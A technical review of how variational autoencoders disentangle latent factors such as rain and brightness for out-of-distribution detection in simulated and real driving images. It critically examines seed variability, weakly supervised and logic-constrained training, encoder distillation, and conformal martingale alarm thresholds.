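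In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), Roy, Misra and colleagues trained six types of VAE on five datasets with three seeds each. On dSprites, a set of small white shapes with five known factors, three runs of their β-VAE (β = 4) that differed only in seed had DCI scores from 0.157 to 0.471, with a mean of 0.305. On 3DShapes, which shows coloured objects in a room, the same type of model scored 0.805 with a standard deviation of 0.011. Roy and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because the factors of 3DShapes are easier to tell apart. The spread can also be small because all the runs are badly entangled, as with the plain VAE on dSprites, which scored 0.100 with a standard deviation of 0.019.

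They also measured how much changing one latent dimension alters the decoded image. This measure was generally steadier across seeds than the DCI, and they suggest that the seed affects how the code is organised more than its overall quality. If so, reseeding mixes factors more often than it loses them.

Their test of β shows how easily seeds and settings get confused. They varied β on dSprites with the seed fixed at 0:

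| β | DCI, seed 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.137 |
| 4 | 0.471 |
| 8 | 0.384 |
| 16 | 0.573 |

Roy and colleagues attribute the dip at β = 8 to a conflict between suppressing dimensions and keeping them. But the value they used at β = 4 comes from the highest-scoring of three seeds. If they had used the seed that scored 0.157, there would have been no dip at β = 8 unless the value there had also been lower. The overall rise from β = 1 to β = 16 is large enough to be credible, but the differences between neighbouring values are too small for their order to be reliable.

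A setting can also leave some dimensions unused. On MPI3D, a dataset with seven factors, the β-VAE used eight of its ten dimensions and had a MIG of 0.049, compared with 0.085 for a plain VAE that used all ten. Roy and colleagues conclude that too few dimensions were left for all the factors. But eight dimensions could still hold seven factors, so the number alone doesn't explain the lower MIG. The stronger penalty may have removed information from the dimensions that stayed active.

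Shi (2026), in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, describes markedly different encoding patterns on dSprites and attributes them to the seed. But the comparison is between plain VAEs with seed 1 and β-VAEs with seed 10, so it doesn't isolate the seed's effect. Shi trained every model with ten seeds but reported only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error for each family, so the results don't show how much two typical runs differ.

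Within the plain family, where the seed was the same, Shi tried two versions of an added objective term that rewards high entropy in each latent dimension. According to one passage, the shape's vertical position is encoded in dimension 6 for one version and dimension 8 for the other, which would be a harmless swap. A later passage describes the position as encoded in dimensions 6 and 8 together. An engineer could correct a swap by renumbering the dimensions, but that would not help if the position is split across both.

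### Why VAEs agree more than the theorem suggests

The rotation argument involves only the decoder and the distribution of codes. A VAE also has an encoder, which outputs a separate standard deviation for each latent dimension and no correlations between dimensions. In two dimensions, each image is therefore encoded as an ellipse whose axes line up with the latent axes.

Suppose the images determine rain precisely and brightness only roughly, so that the ideal code has variance 0.1 in the first dimension and 0.9 in the second. If the decoder rotates the latent space by 45°, the ideal ellipse tilts, and the encoder has no way to output a tilted ellipse. For a plain VAE whose ideal codes are Gaussian with variances a and b, the best upright ellipse lowers the training objective by

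½ ln[(a + b)² / 4ab].

With variances of 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is 0.51 nats per image, so training favors the unrotated axes. When a = b, the ellipse is a circle and the loss is zero, so training again favors no particular axes. This was the case in the earlier heavy rain example, where the variance was 0.1 in both dimensions.

Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, credit Rolinek and colleagues (2019) and Reizinger and colleagues (2022) with a more general account of this preference. According to this account, VAE training favours decoders whose Jacobian matrix has columns perpendicular to each other. Each column lists how much each pixel changes after a small step along one latent dimension. Rotating the latent space usually makes the columns no longer perpendicular.

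The preferred axes may not be the factors an engineer cares about. If heavier rain and stronger light both brighten the same part of the sky, their pixel changes overlap and are not perpendicular. A preference for perpendicular changes could then lead the model to learn axes that mix the two. Galperin and Köthe also distinguish codes that recover the true factors from codes that are only the same in every run, and they aim for the second.

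### Counting the dimensions that survive a new seed

Their own model is a normalizing flow, a generative model whose network runs exactly in both directions and therefore has one latent dimension for every colour value in the image. Glow is another example. They add a penalty to the usual likelihood training,

λ · (Σᵢ ln‖Jᵢ‖ − ln|J|),

where Jᵢ is column i of the Jacobian, |J| is the absolute value of its determinant and λ sets the strength. The bracket is zero when all the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. After training, they sort the dimensions by how much the images vary along each one, measured as an entropy, and call the result an entropy-ordered flow.

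To count the dimensions that two runs share, they proceed as follows.

1. Take the same 256 training images for both networks and compute the decoder's Jacobian at each image's code.
2. Replace each Jacobian by the nearest orthogonal matrix, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1.
3. For each dimension of the first network and each dimension of the second, compute the squared cosine of the angle between their columns, averaged over the images. Identical directions give 1 and perpendicular ones give 0. Squaring removes any difference in sign.
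4. Use the Hungarian algorithm to pair the dimensions one to one so that the sum of these similarities is as large as possible. This undoes any change in their order.
5. Count a pair as stable if its similarity is at least 0.5, and average the count over pairs of seeds.

Step 2 guards against false matches. When Galperin and Köthe applied random rotations to the axes of two trained flows, the raw squared cosines gave 527 "stable" dimensions, because a few strong directions dominated many of the columns. Adding step 2 reduced the count to the correct value, 0.

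The images were small CelebA face photographs with 2,352 colour values each. The VAEs had 32 latent dimensions, and Galperin and Köthe tuned each type for stability. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between dimensions, while AnnealedVAE lets more information through as training proceeds.

| Model | Latent dimensions | Stable dimensions per pair of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 1 | 2,352 | 121 |
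| FactorVAE | 32 | 15.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 32 | 10.3 |
| β-VAE | 32 | 9.7 |
| AnnealedVAE | 32 | 5.4 |
| Flow without the penalty | 2,352 | 0 |

As the rotation argument predicts, none of the ordinary flow's dimensions reappeared when the seed changed. Almost a third of the β-VAE's dimensions did, even though it has no explicit penalty on the angles between columns. This supports the claim that VAEs have preferred axes, although most of the dimensions did not reappear. As a share of all dimensions, FactorVAE does better than the entropy-ordered flow, at about 49% against 5%. That measure puts the flow at a disadvantage because many of its dimensions encode only noise, which has no preferred axes.

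A threshold on the similarity of decoder columns may be too strict for OOD reasoning. Shifting a column by one pixel lowers its similarity to the original to about 0.25 or 0.30 on average, although a person would give both the same name. A KL score also depends on the encoder. Galperin and Köthe therefore compared the codes themselves and found that about six leading dimensions of FactorVAE had a squared correlation of at least 0.95 between seeds. The decoder directions of its six best-matched dimensions agreed less well, at 0.70 to 0.89. A few strong dimensions used for this reasoning might therefore survive retraining, even if the decoder renders their effects somewhat differently.

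Directions that are stable across training runs can't always be given a useful name. On dSprites, the entropy-ordered flow with λ = 1 had a DCI of only 0.07, against 0.25 for β-TCVAE, though on 3DShapes it scored higher, at 0.52 against 0.42. The stability counts come from aligned faces, and Galperin and Köthe warn that their method doesn't yet disentangle data with several separate groups of images. This may be a problem for a dataset that combines, for example, tunnels and open roads.

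### Driving images

Ramakrishna and colleagues trained only one network per trial when searching for β and the number of dimensions, so a difference between two trials could come from the settings or from the seed. For each MIG, they drew new samples from the same network five times, which reduced sampling noise but not the effect of the seed.

The much lower MIG from random search may therefore reflect worse settings or an unlucky run. The close agreement between grid search and Bayesian optimisation is some evidence that the search result is repeatable, but it is no evidence that the mapping is repeatable, because swapping dimensions doesn't change the MIG.

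The shorter paper that preceded the study used the same settings, but its dimension for rain was 30 instead of 2, and its dimension for illumination was 3 instead of 25. The training images also differed, so the change can't be attributed to the random seed. It still shows that matching settings don't justify reusing an old mapping.

An outdated mapping would also harm the overall detector, which uses five selected dimensions. Ramakrishna and colleagues found that these five scored higher than all 30 together on both the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, and *minimum sensitivity*, the detector's sensitivity to the factor it detects worst. If an engineer retrained the network but kept the old list of five, the detector might rely on dimensions that carry little information.

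Minimum sensitivity should be a good test for a missing factor, since a detector that did not respond to rain would score badly however well it handled brightness, but the printed definition makes the results hard to interpret. Ramakrishna and colleagues measure sensitivity by recall, which is normally the share of OOD images that the detector catches. Their printed formula instead divides true alarms by all alarms, which is precision. If a detector catches 90 of 100 OOD images and raises 60 false alarms, its recall is 90%, but their formula gives 60%. Unless their program used the standard definition, a low minimum sensitivity could be due to many false alarms rather than a factor that the network failed to encode.

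Separating the effect of the seed from the effect of the settings would take little computing time compared with the original search. The grid search took about 30 minutes per network, so training ten more seeds at the chosen settings would take roughly five hours. Matching dimensions across those ten networks would show whether any had simply swapped places, and rendering the same frames at several rain levels would show whether rain had mixed with another factor or disappeared. Repeating the test with the same ten seeds at a second β would then show the effect of β.

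## Assigning a factor to a chosen dimension during training

An engineer who retrains a β-VAE has to find the rain dimension again. The alternative is to assign rain to a dimension before training, say dimension 3, and add terms to the objective that penalise the network when dimension 3 doesn't follow rain or when other dimensions do. Swapping dimensions 3 and 17, or applying a rotation that mixes them, then changes the value of the objective, so training favours putting rain in dimension 3 every time. The added terms need some information about the rain in the training images, because the impossibility theorem rules out recovering the factors from images alone without further assumptions.

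Rahiminasab's doctoral thesis, *Disentangling latent space of variational autoencoder with distribution dependent guarantees* (2024), gives a practical reason for assigning the factor during training. If engineers choose the dimension afterwards, the mapping can differ between training and use. A trained encoder does not change in use, so this presumably means that the dimension that responds most strongly to rain in the calibration images may not do so in new ones.

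### Labels, rankings and matched pairs

*Weak supervision* is information about the training images that falls short of a full set of labels for every factor. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, analyse three grades of it:

- A label gives the value of one factor in an image, such as 40% rain.
- A ranking states which of two images has more rain, but not how much either has.
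- A matched pair is two images that share the value of a known factor, or that differ only in that factor. Nobody has to know the value itself.

Matched pairs are often the easiest to collect. For example, Shu and colleagues note that finding photographs of different people wearing the same glasses is easier than defining labels for styles of glasses.

They split disentanglement into two properties. As defined for an encoder, dimension 3 is *consistent* with rain if its value stays the same as long as the rain does, even when other factors vary. It is *restrictive* if changing only the rain changes no other dimension. A detector needs both properties, because without consistency a dark street could set off the rain alarm, and without restrictiveness rain could also set off the brightness alarm.

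An engineer can measure consistency with matched pairs alone. The normalised score is 1 − A/B, where A is the average squared difference in dimension 3 between two images with the same rain, and B is the same average for two random images. If A is 0.2 and B is 2.0, the score is 0.9.

Shu and colleagues prove that labels for rain, rankings by rain, and pairs of images with the same rain each guarantee that dimension 3 is consistent with rain, but none of them guarantees restrictiveness. For example, suppose brightness is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, whatever the rain. A network could encode the rain correctly in dimension 3 and store brightness b in dimension 6 as b when the rain is light and as 1 − b when it is heavy. It would reproduce every image and match every rain label. But if the rain on a street with brightness 0.2 went from light to heavy, dimension 6 would change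 from 0.2 to 0.8.

By contrast, pairs that differ only in rain guarantee restrictiveness but not consistency. Covering every factor with either type of pair guarantees full disentanglement. In the example, rankings by brightness would rule out the reversed code in dimension 6. Overlapping sets of pairs can also provide a guarantee. If rain and brightness change in one set, and brightness and road type change in another, the two sets together guarantee restrictiveness for brightness.

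These results rest on strong assumptions. Every factor must be exactly recoverable from the image, which is impossible if heavy rain hides the road. Training must also reproduce the distribution of images and supervision exactly. Even then, the guarantee covers only the distribution that the training images came from, which by definition excludes OOD images.

Shu and colleagues tested the theory with GANs on five datasets of simple images, then fitted an encoder to each trained generator. When they supervised every factor with pairs or rankings, the MIG was consistently high. They also trained 864 models on 3DShapes, each targeting one property of one factor or a small set of factors. Consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated across these models, although neither implies the other. They attribute this correlation to built-in biases of the networks, and think it led many earlier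 researchers to believe that labelling a factor was enough to disentangle it, which may often be true for simple images like these.

Later work needs less information. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) shows that it can be enough to know how many factors changed between two images, but not which ones. This doesn't determine which dimension represents rain, so someone still has to find out afterwards. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) starts from guarantees that require changes to exactly one factor at a time, in suitably different pairs, with each change breaking the factor's dependence on the others. It weakens these conditions, but then guarantees only that blocks of factors are separated from each other. If rain and brightness were in the same block, this would not help to tell them apart.

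### Two rules for each factor

In their 2022 study, Rahiminasab and colleagues turned matched pairs into a training method for CARLA images. They used two rain levels and two of the simulator's towns, which they call cities, and sorted the images into four partitions of 750 images each:

| | City 3 (rural roads) | City 4 (highways) |
|---|---|---|
| Low rain | P1 | P3 |
| Moderate rain | P2 | P4 |

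P1 and P2 differ in rain but not in city, as do P3 and P4. P1 and P3 differ in city but not in rain, as do P2 and P4. Rahiminasab and colleagues gave their VAE 30 latent dimensions and assigned dimension 3 to rain and dimension 6 to city.

To compare image x from one partition with image y from another, they compute the KL divergence between the two codes in a given dimension:

D(x, y) = ½ [ln(σy²/σx²) + (σx² + (μx − μy)²)/σy² − 1].

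This is the KL score with y's bell curve in place of the standard normal. When both variances are 0.1, D is 5 if the means are 1 apart and about 0.01 if they are 0.05 apart.

The *adaptation rule* requires D to be large in dimension 3 when the rain differs. The *isolation rule* requires D to be small in the other 29 dimensions. The same two rules apply to city and dimension 6.

Because Rahiminasab and colleagues don't expect full disentanglement on complex images, they write the rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. A network trained on such rules is called a logic tensor network. They scale the divergences to lie between 0 and 1, and for each pair of partitions the losses are

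adaptation loss = √(mean of (1 − a)²)

isolation loss = 1 − √(mean of (1 − b)²),

where a is the scaled divergence in the assigned dimension and b is the one in the remaining dimensions. With values of a of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for three pairs of images, the adaptation loss is 0.54. A plain average of 1 − a would give 0.40, so the rule puts extra weight on the pair that the dimension fails to separate.

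The full objective is the average of six losses, which training minimises:

Loss = ⅙ (reconstruction + regularisation + adaptation(rain) + isolation(rain) + adaptation(city) + isolation(city)).

The first two are the usual VAE terms, with the KL score as regularisation.

Rahiminasab and colleagues' printed formula multiplies the losses from each factor's two pairs of partitions, so the result can be low even when one loss is high. Adaptation losses of 0.1 in city 3 and 0.9 in city 4 give 0.09, the same as 0.3 in both. A dimension that separated the rain levels perfectly on rural roads and not at all on highways would have a combined adaptation loss of zero. Combining the losses p and q as p + q − pq, the fuzzy "or", would avoid this, because the result is zero only if both losses are.

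The isolation rule may also push the other 28 dimensions to ignore differences besides the one it targets. Images from P1 and P2 share a city, so keeping dimension 6 constant across them is the consistency condition for city. Rahiminasab and colleagues don't say whether the simulator rendered both images from the same position. If it didn't, the images can also differ in traffic or in the bend of the road. Ignoring those differences doesn't harm the two reasoners, but it makes the rest of the code less useful for explaining anything else.

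Rahiminasab and colleagues describe matched pairs as the weakest of the three grades of supervision. In their scheme, though, someone must still know the rain level and city of every image to sort it, even if no one has to measure exact values, and their 2025 paper treats the partitions as implicit labels. Each new factor also multiplies the number of partitions. Five factors with three levels each would need 243 partitions, or 182,250 images at 750 per partition.

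### The CARLA test

The test images added heavy rain, no rain and a third town, city 5, which consists of urban roads. After training, Rahiminasab and colleagues fitted a mixture of two bell curves to the codes in each assigned dimension, and treated an image as OOD for a factor if it was unlikely to belong to the mixture. They compared their method with three others, choosing the settings for each:

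| Method | AUROC, rain | AUROC, city | Information about rain (nats) | Information about city (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-constrained VAE | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Dimension chosen after training | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Pairwise VAE | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Matched pairs, changed factor unnamed | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | at most 0.01 | at most 0.01 |

The last two columns give the mutual information between each factor and the dimension chosen for it, measured on training images. For the logic-constrained VAE, no other dimension carried more than 0.02 nats of information about either factor, so the isolation rule seems to have worked. The weakness in the adaptation formula doesn't seem to have mattered. If dimension 3 had encoded rain in only one of the two cities while carrying almost no information about the city, it could have carried only about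 0.13 nats about rain, well below the measured 0.36.

The second row is a retrained version of the method of Ramakrishna and colleagues, which picks the most responsive dimension after training. It picked dimension 125 for both factors. Its AUROC of 0.25 for city means that an image from the unfamiliar city got a higher OOD score than one from a familiar city in only a quarter of comparisons. With 648 images of each kind, sampling noise can't explain a value this far below 0.5, unless the images were very similar to each other.

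A detector can fall below 0.5 if unfamiliar images have more ordinary codes than familiar ones. Suppose the familiar cities have means near −2 and 2 in dimension 125, and the new city has means near 0. A KL score would then be higher for the familiar images than for the new ones. Reversing the scores would turn 0.25 into 0.75, but nobody would know to reverse them without images of the new city.

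Rahiminasab and colleagues blame the late choice of dimension, because the one selected on calibration images was not the one that encoded the city in the test images. Their figures suggest that the mixing of factors within a dimension was at least as much of a problem. Dimension 49 carried 0.16 nats of information about city, barely more than dimension 125, and both carried 0.28 nats about rain, so choosing dimension 49 for city might have changed little.

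The baseline may also have been poorly tuned. Rahiminasab and colleagues searched for its β between 2 and 10 and chose 3.13, with 152 dimensions. That range excluded the 1.4 that Ramakrishna and colleagues had chosen. The images were different, so the best β may also differ, but 0.25 is still weak evidence of the older method's best performance.

The description of the rain test is not quite consistent. The test used 1,296 images from the four training partitions and 1,296 from the other eight, and Rahiminasab and colleagues state that the numbers of in-distribution and OOD images were equal. But two of those eight partitions show city 5 in low or moderate rain, where only the city is unfamiliar. If these counted as OOD, a rain reasoner that ignored the city could not have scored above about 0.88, so an AUROC of 0.98 would suggest that rain was poorly isolated. They more likely counted as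 in-distribution, in which case the 0.98 is a fair result but the numbers were not equal.

The rain levels are also unclear. Heavy rain is an intensity of 0.008 to 0.009, which would be practically no rain on CARLA's scale of 0 to 100, so the numbers probably belong to another scale. City is defined even more loosely, since the three towns differ in road type, buildings and vegetation, and dimension 6 could follow any of these. Rahiminasab and colleagues also don't report runs with different random seeds, so the size of the gap between the methods could depend partly on the seed.

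### Why high mutual information was not enough

Chen and Batmanghelich's pairwise VAE learns from similarity scores for pairs of images. Rahiminasab and colleagues trained a separate pairwise VAE for each factor and assigned that factor to dimension 0. For the city factor, this dimension had 0.69 nats of information, the same as in the logic-constrained VAE, but its AUROC for the unseen city was about 0.5.

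With two equally common cities, a dimension can carry at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about the city. Both models reached this maximum, so they told city 3 from city 4 perfectly on the training images. But the measurement didn't include any images of city 5, the new city. If codes are near −1 for cities 3 and 5 and near 1 for city 4, the mutual information is at its maximum, but the detector can't recognise city 5 as new. City 5 is detectable only if its codes fall between the two clusters or beyond them, and neither the adaptation rule nor the isolation rule ensures that.

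The mismatch is reversed for rain. The logic-constrained VAE captured only about half the possible information about low and moderate rain, but it detected unfamiliar rain better than unfamiliar cities. Scores such as the MIG, which use the same kind of measurement, therefore can't replace a test on OOD images. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) argues that all existing measures of whether a model has recovered the true factors can mislead, although its analysis doesn't cover encoders with random outputs, such as a VAE's.

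### Putting the levels in order

The adaptation rule requires different rain levels to have different codes, but not in any particular order. With three levels, the order moderate, low, heavy would satisfy the rule. In *Interpretable Latent Space for Meteorological Out-of-Distribution Detection via Weak Supervision*, Das, Yuhas and colleagues (2024) assign one latent dimension to one factor, which can be rain, darkness or lightness. They add a classification loss and a positional loss to the objective to encourage that dimension to separate the factor's intensities and order them from weakest to strongest.

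Unlike a KL score, an ordered dimension can show whether an image lies above or below the range seen in training. Das and colleagues needed labels for only 25% of the training data. The results of Shu and colleagues imply that labels for rain can at best guarantee that the rain dimension is unaffected by other factors. That is enough for a rain alarm, but a brightness alarm would need separate supervision.

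Das and colleagues tested the method on CARLA and on Duckietown, a miniature town for small self-driving robots. On CARLA they report F1-scores and precision at least 15 points above existing methods, again in a comparison run by the method's own developers. They generated the rain using two techniques, so it is still unknown how the dimension responds to natural rain.

The closest comparison on real photographs uses the older approach of choosing the dimension after training. In *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024) drove a Duckietown robot on three indoor tracks and one outdoor track. They trained a β-VAE on images in low and medium light, then picked the brightness dimension and tested it on images in bright light, where it reached an AUROC of 0.852. They used β = 1.4 and 30 dimensions, settings that were ruled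 out or not chosen in the 2022 comparison. Choosing the dimension after training can evidently work quite well when there is only one factor to find, so the case for assigning it in advance is stronger when several factors have to be kept separate.

### A smaller encoder for onboard computers

In December 2025, Rahiminasab and colleagues used assigned dimensions to shrink the encoder for computers with little memory. They used distillation, training a small *student* encoder to imitate the codes of a larger *teacher*. The teacher was a logic-constrained VAE with rain assigned to dimension 3 and city, now called background, to dimension 6. It scored 0.97 and 0.88, close to the 2022 results, although they describe its network as having five convolutional layers instead of four. This is the nearest thing to a check that the assigned mapping survives retraining, but they again report no repeat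 runs with different seeds.

The student's main objective is to minimise the divergence between its codes and the teacher's. Two constraints are meant to preserve disentanglement. Both use a measure of how well the student's code fits a value t drawn at random from the teacher's code:

fit = −½ [ln σ² + (t − μ)²/σ²],

where μ and σ belong to the student. Apart from a constant, this is the log-probability of t under the student's code.

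- *Adaptability*: for two images that differ only in rain, the fit in dimension 3 should be the same.
- *Isolation*: the change in fit from one image to the other should be the same in dimension 3 as it is on average in the remaining dimensions.

Training allows small violations and raises the weight of a constraint for as long as the violation exceeds a set margin.

Neither constraint directly requires the student to distinguish the rain levels. Suppose the teacher's means in dimension 3 are −1 for low rain and 1 for moderate rain, and the student outputs 0 for both with the same variance. The student fits both images equally badly on average, so adaptability holds even though dimension 3 no longer contains information about rain. If the other dimensions fit both images equally well, isolation holds too. The main objective prevents this outcome by penalising any departure from the teacher's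 codes.

The "Rademacher guarantees" in the paper's title limit how far the average loss on new images can exceed the loss on the training images. They are based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a family of models can fit random noise. They assume that the teacher is already disentangled and that the new images come from the same distribution as the training images, so they don't cover how well the student detects OOD images.

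The limit is also too loose to be useful. With the constants Rahiminasab and colleagues list for the half-size student, their formula allows a gap of about 10³⁷ for a distillation loss that cannot exceed 1. Their joint statement about all the losses holds with probability at least 1 − 14δ for two factors. At their δ of 0.1, this minimum is −0.4, which any probability satisfies. They show that the calculated complexity falls as the number of images grows, but it would have to fall by dozens of orders of magnitude for the limit to be useful for this encoder.

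The practical results are more useful. Rahiminasab and colleagues ran the encoders on the processor of a Jetson Nano, a small low-power computer common in robotics, because another network may need the graphics chip:

| Encoder | Size | Time per image | AUROC, rain | AUROC, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 12.4 MB | 131.83 ms | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Student with half the neurons | 4.37 MB | 54.33 ms | about 0.86 | about 0.80 |

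The student processes about 18 images per second, compared with fewer than 8 for the teacher. Rahiminasab and colleagues describe its performance as preserved, but this is too favorable, because the chance of wrongly ranking a familiar image above one with unfamiliar rain rises from 3% for the teacher to about 14% for the student.

They don't report results for a student trained without the two constraints, so it isn't clear how much the constraints contribute. Bansal and colleagues used no such constraints when they compressed their brightness detector for the same type of computer. Removing layers and weights and lowering the numerical precision cut its running time by 38% and its AUROC by about 1%, though their detector tracked only one factor.

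## Naming the factor behind an alarm at run time

Engineers who know which latent dimension follows rain, whether they chose it after training or assigned it beforehand, still need a rule for when its KL score is high enough to attribute an alarm to rain. Ramakrishna and colleagues' detector compares each camera frame's scores with those of familiar images, adds up the evidence over recent frames, and raises separate alarms for the whole scene and for each factor.

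### From one frame to three scores

The camera of their simulated car takes 13 frames a second. The encoder codes each frame, and the program reduces the code to three numbers:

- The detector's score is the average KL score of dimensions 0, 2, 20, 25 and 29.
- The rain reasoner's score is the KL score of dimension 2.
- The brightness reasoner's score is the KL score of dimension 25.

Each number then goes through the same three statistical steps. Ramakrishna and colleagues average the detector's KL scores in one formula and sum them in another. The difference does not matter if they treat the calibration images the same way, because the next step uses only each score's rank.

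### The conformal p-value

Ramakrishna and colleagues kept 2,000 of their 6,000 training images out of the encoder's training and used them as a *calibration set*. The *conformal p-value* of a new frame is the share of calibration images that score at least as high:

p = (number of calibration images with a score ≥ the frame's score) / 2,000.

If the frame comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A very small p means that almost no calibration image scored as high as the frame.

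The calibration images came from the same eight scenes as the training images, so the encoder may have trained on neighbouring frames nearly identical to them. The calibration scores could therefore be lower than the scores from a new drive in familiar weather, making the new drive look unusual. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) avoided this problem for a simulated braking system by recording 2,040 calibration images in additional simulator runs.

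The formula gives p = 0 when a frame scores higher than every calibration image, which is common for OOD frames. The next step raises p to a negative power, so a single zero would produce an infinite result and set off the alarm at once. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use a version that can't be zero:

p = (1 + number of calibration images with a score ≥ the frame's score) / (number of calibration images + 1).

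With 2,000 calibration images, the smallest possible value is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005. Ramakrishna and colleagues print the formula without the added ones, but their alarms took about 12 frames on average, so their program probably replaced zeros with a small positive number.

### The martingale over 20 frames

A single small p-value is weak evidence because familiar images occasionally produce one too. The second step therefore combines the last 20 p-values into a *martingale*, a term for a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The gambler bets on small p-values, and each frame multiplies the fortune by εp^(ε−1), where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the fortune by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Familiar frames give uniform p-values, for which the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit from them.

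To avoid having to choose ε, the program averages over all its values:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ εpᵢ^(ε−1) dε,

where the product runs over the last 20 frames. M becomes large only if many of those frames have small p-values. If all 20 are 1, ln M is −ln 21, or about −3.0, which is its minimum.

*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) uses Ville's inequality, which guarantees that a martingale run from the start of a sequence has at most a 1/C chance of ever reaching C times its starting value. The inequality requires the observations to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Video frames are not exchangeable, because each one resembles the last. The simulated car moves at 0.5 metres per second and covers only 77 centimetres in 20 frames, or 1.5 seconds. Cai and Koutsoukos introduced the sliding window for this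 reason, and they acknowledge that the p-values inside it need not be independent or uniform.

The frames also share one calibration set. If the scores in that set happen to be low, the p-values of all test points tend to be too small (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Bates and colleagues calculate the effect on Fisher's test, which, like M, depends on the product of the p-values. With three times as many test points as calibration points, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has a real rate of 20.5%. For 20 frames and 2,000 calibration images, their formula gives only about 5.1%, so the resemblance between successive frames is the more serious problem here.

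### The cumulative sum and its threshold

The last step is a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which adds up the evidence from frame to frame and never falls below zero:

S(t+1) = max(0, S(t) + ln M(t) − ω).

The constant ω stops the sum from growing in ordinary driving, and an alarm sounds when S passes a threshold τ. Ramakrishna and colleagues set ω = 14 and τ = 100 for the detector, and ω = 18 and τ = 130 for both reasoners.

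This example uses these settings with invented scores. On a dry road, 1,000 of the 2,000 calibration images score at least as high as each frame, so p is about 0.5. When heavy rain starts, dimension 2 scores 3.0 and the other four dimensions score 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, so the detector's average is 1.0. No calibration image scores as high on either the average or dimension 2, so the detector and the rain reasoner both get p = 1/2,001 for every rainy frame.

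| Rainy frames so far | ln M | Detector's sum (alarm above 100) | Rain reasoner's sum (alarm above 130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 32.5 | 44.2 | 28.4 |
| 12 | 43.1 | 97.0 | 73.2 |
| 13 | 48.5 | 131.6 | 103.8 |
| 14 | 54.1 | 171.7 | 139.9 |

A single odd frame has almost no effect. The detector raises an alarm after 13 rainy frames, or one second, and the reasoner identifies rain one frame later.

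The sum can also keep an alarm on long after its cause has ended. If the rain in the example lasted ten seconds, the sum would pass 9,000 and take about 45 seconds of dry driving to fall below 100. Cai and Koutsoukos typically reset the sum to zero after an alarm, which avoids this.

Part of the problem is that the sum counts each frame up to 20 times, once for every window that contains it. Cai and Koutsoukos used a sliding window or a cumulative sum, but Ramakrishna and colleagues used both. Volkhonskiy and colleagues' CUSUM adds only the newest frame's contribution. *Testing randomness* (2019) describes an equivalent rule, which raises an alarm when the martingale has grown by a set factor since its lowest point after the previous alarm.

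### Thresholds tuned by hand

Ramakrishna and colleagues chose ω and τ based on false alarms in several trial runs, so the p-values don't guarantee a false alarm rate. If the p-values in a window were independent and uniform, M would average 1 and exceed e¹⁴ in fewer than one window in a million. Ramakrishna and colleagues still subtracted 14 at every frame, which suggests that familiar frames produced far larger values of M than this assumption predicts.

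The settings also don't transfer between datasets. For real photographs, Ramakrishna and colleagues used ω = 2 and τ = 10 with a window of 30 images. Volkhonskiy and colleagues note that their cumulative sum loses its theoretical validity, so they check it by simulation. Newer theory doesn't remove the difficulty for video, because *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) uses p-values that are independent and uniform before the change.

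### Reading the alarms together

The three alarms together indicate a cause. Ramakrishna and colleagues tested the main combinations in 20-second CARLA scenes of 260 frames each. In scenes with a weather change, the change came after two seconds.

| Detector | Rain reasoner | Brightness reasoner | Reading | Test scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | Silent | Familiar scene | No rain, no added brightness, road 3 |
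| Alarm | Alarm | Silent | Rain | Rain rises from 40% to 60% |
| Alarm | Silent | Alarm | Brightness | Brightness rises from 25% to 60% |
| Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Both factors | Rain rises from 50% to 75%, brightness from 40% to 60% |
| Alarm | Silent | Silent | Something not on the list | Road 7, no rain, no added brightness |

In the plotted runs, every scene produced the expected pattern. The rain reasoner's output rose slightly when only the brightness changed, but stayed below its threshold. This is encouraging because the two reasoners' sensitivity profiles overlap so much. However, a stronger change in brightness might have pushed it over the threshold, and the table would then have listed both factors as causes.

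The table has no row for cases where the reasoner fires but the detector does not. This can happen because the detector averages five dimensions, so a large rise in one can leave the average too low to trigger an alarm when the other four scores are ordinary. An engineer would then have to decide whether to trust the reasoner.

The familiar scene may have included a road that was not in the training data. Ramakrishna and colleagues list roads 1 to 3 as the training range, but the training scenes they describe use only roads 1 and 2. If that description is complete, the detector raised an alarm for one new road but not for another, so "something not on the list" would not reliably include new roads.

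### Accuracy in CARLA

The detector reached an F1-score of 96.98% on the familiar scene, the scene with both changes, and the new road. Its minimum sensitivity, measured on the two scenes where only one factor changed, was 96%. The earlier detector by Ramakrishna and colleagues, which used nine dimensions, had an F1-score of 91.10%.

The paper swaps the formulas for precision and recall, so its "precision" is the share of OOD images that the detector catches. The swap affects the minimum sensitivity but not the F1-score, which is symmetric in precision and recall.

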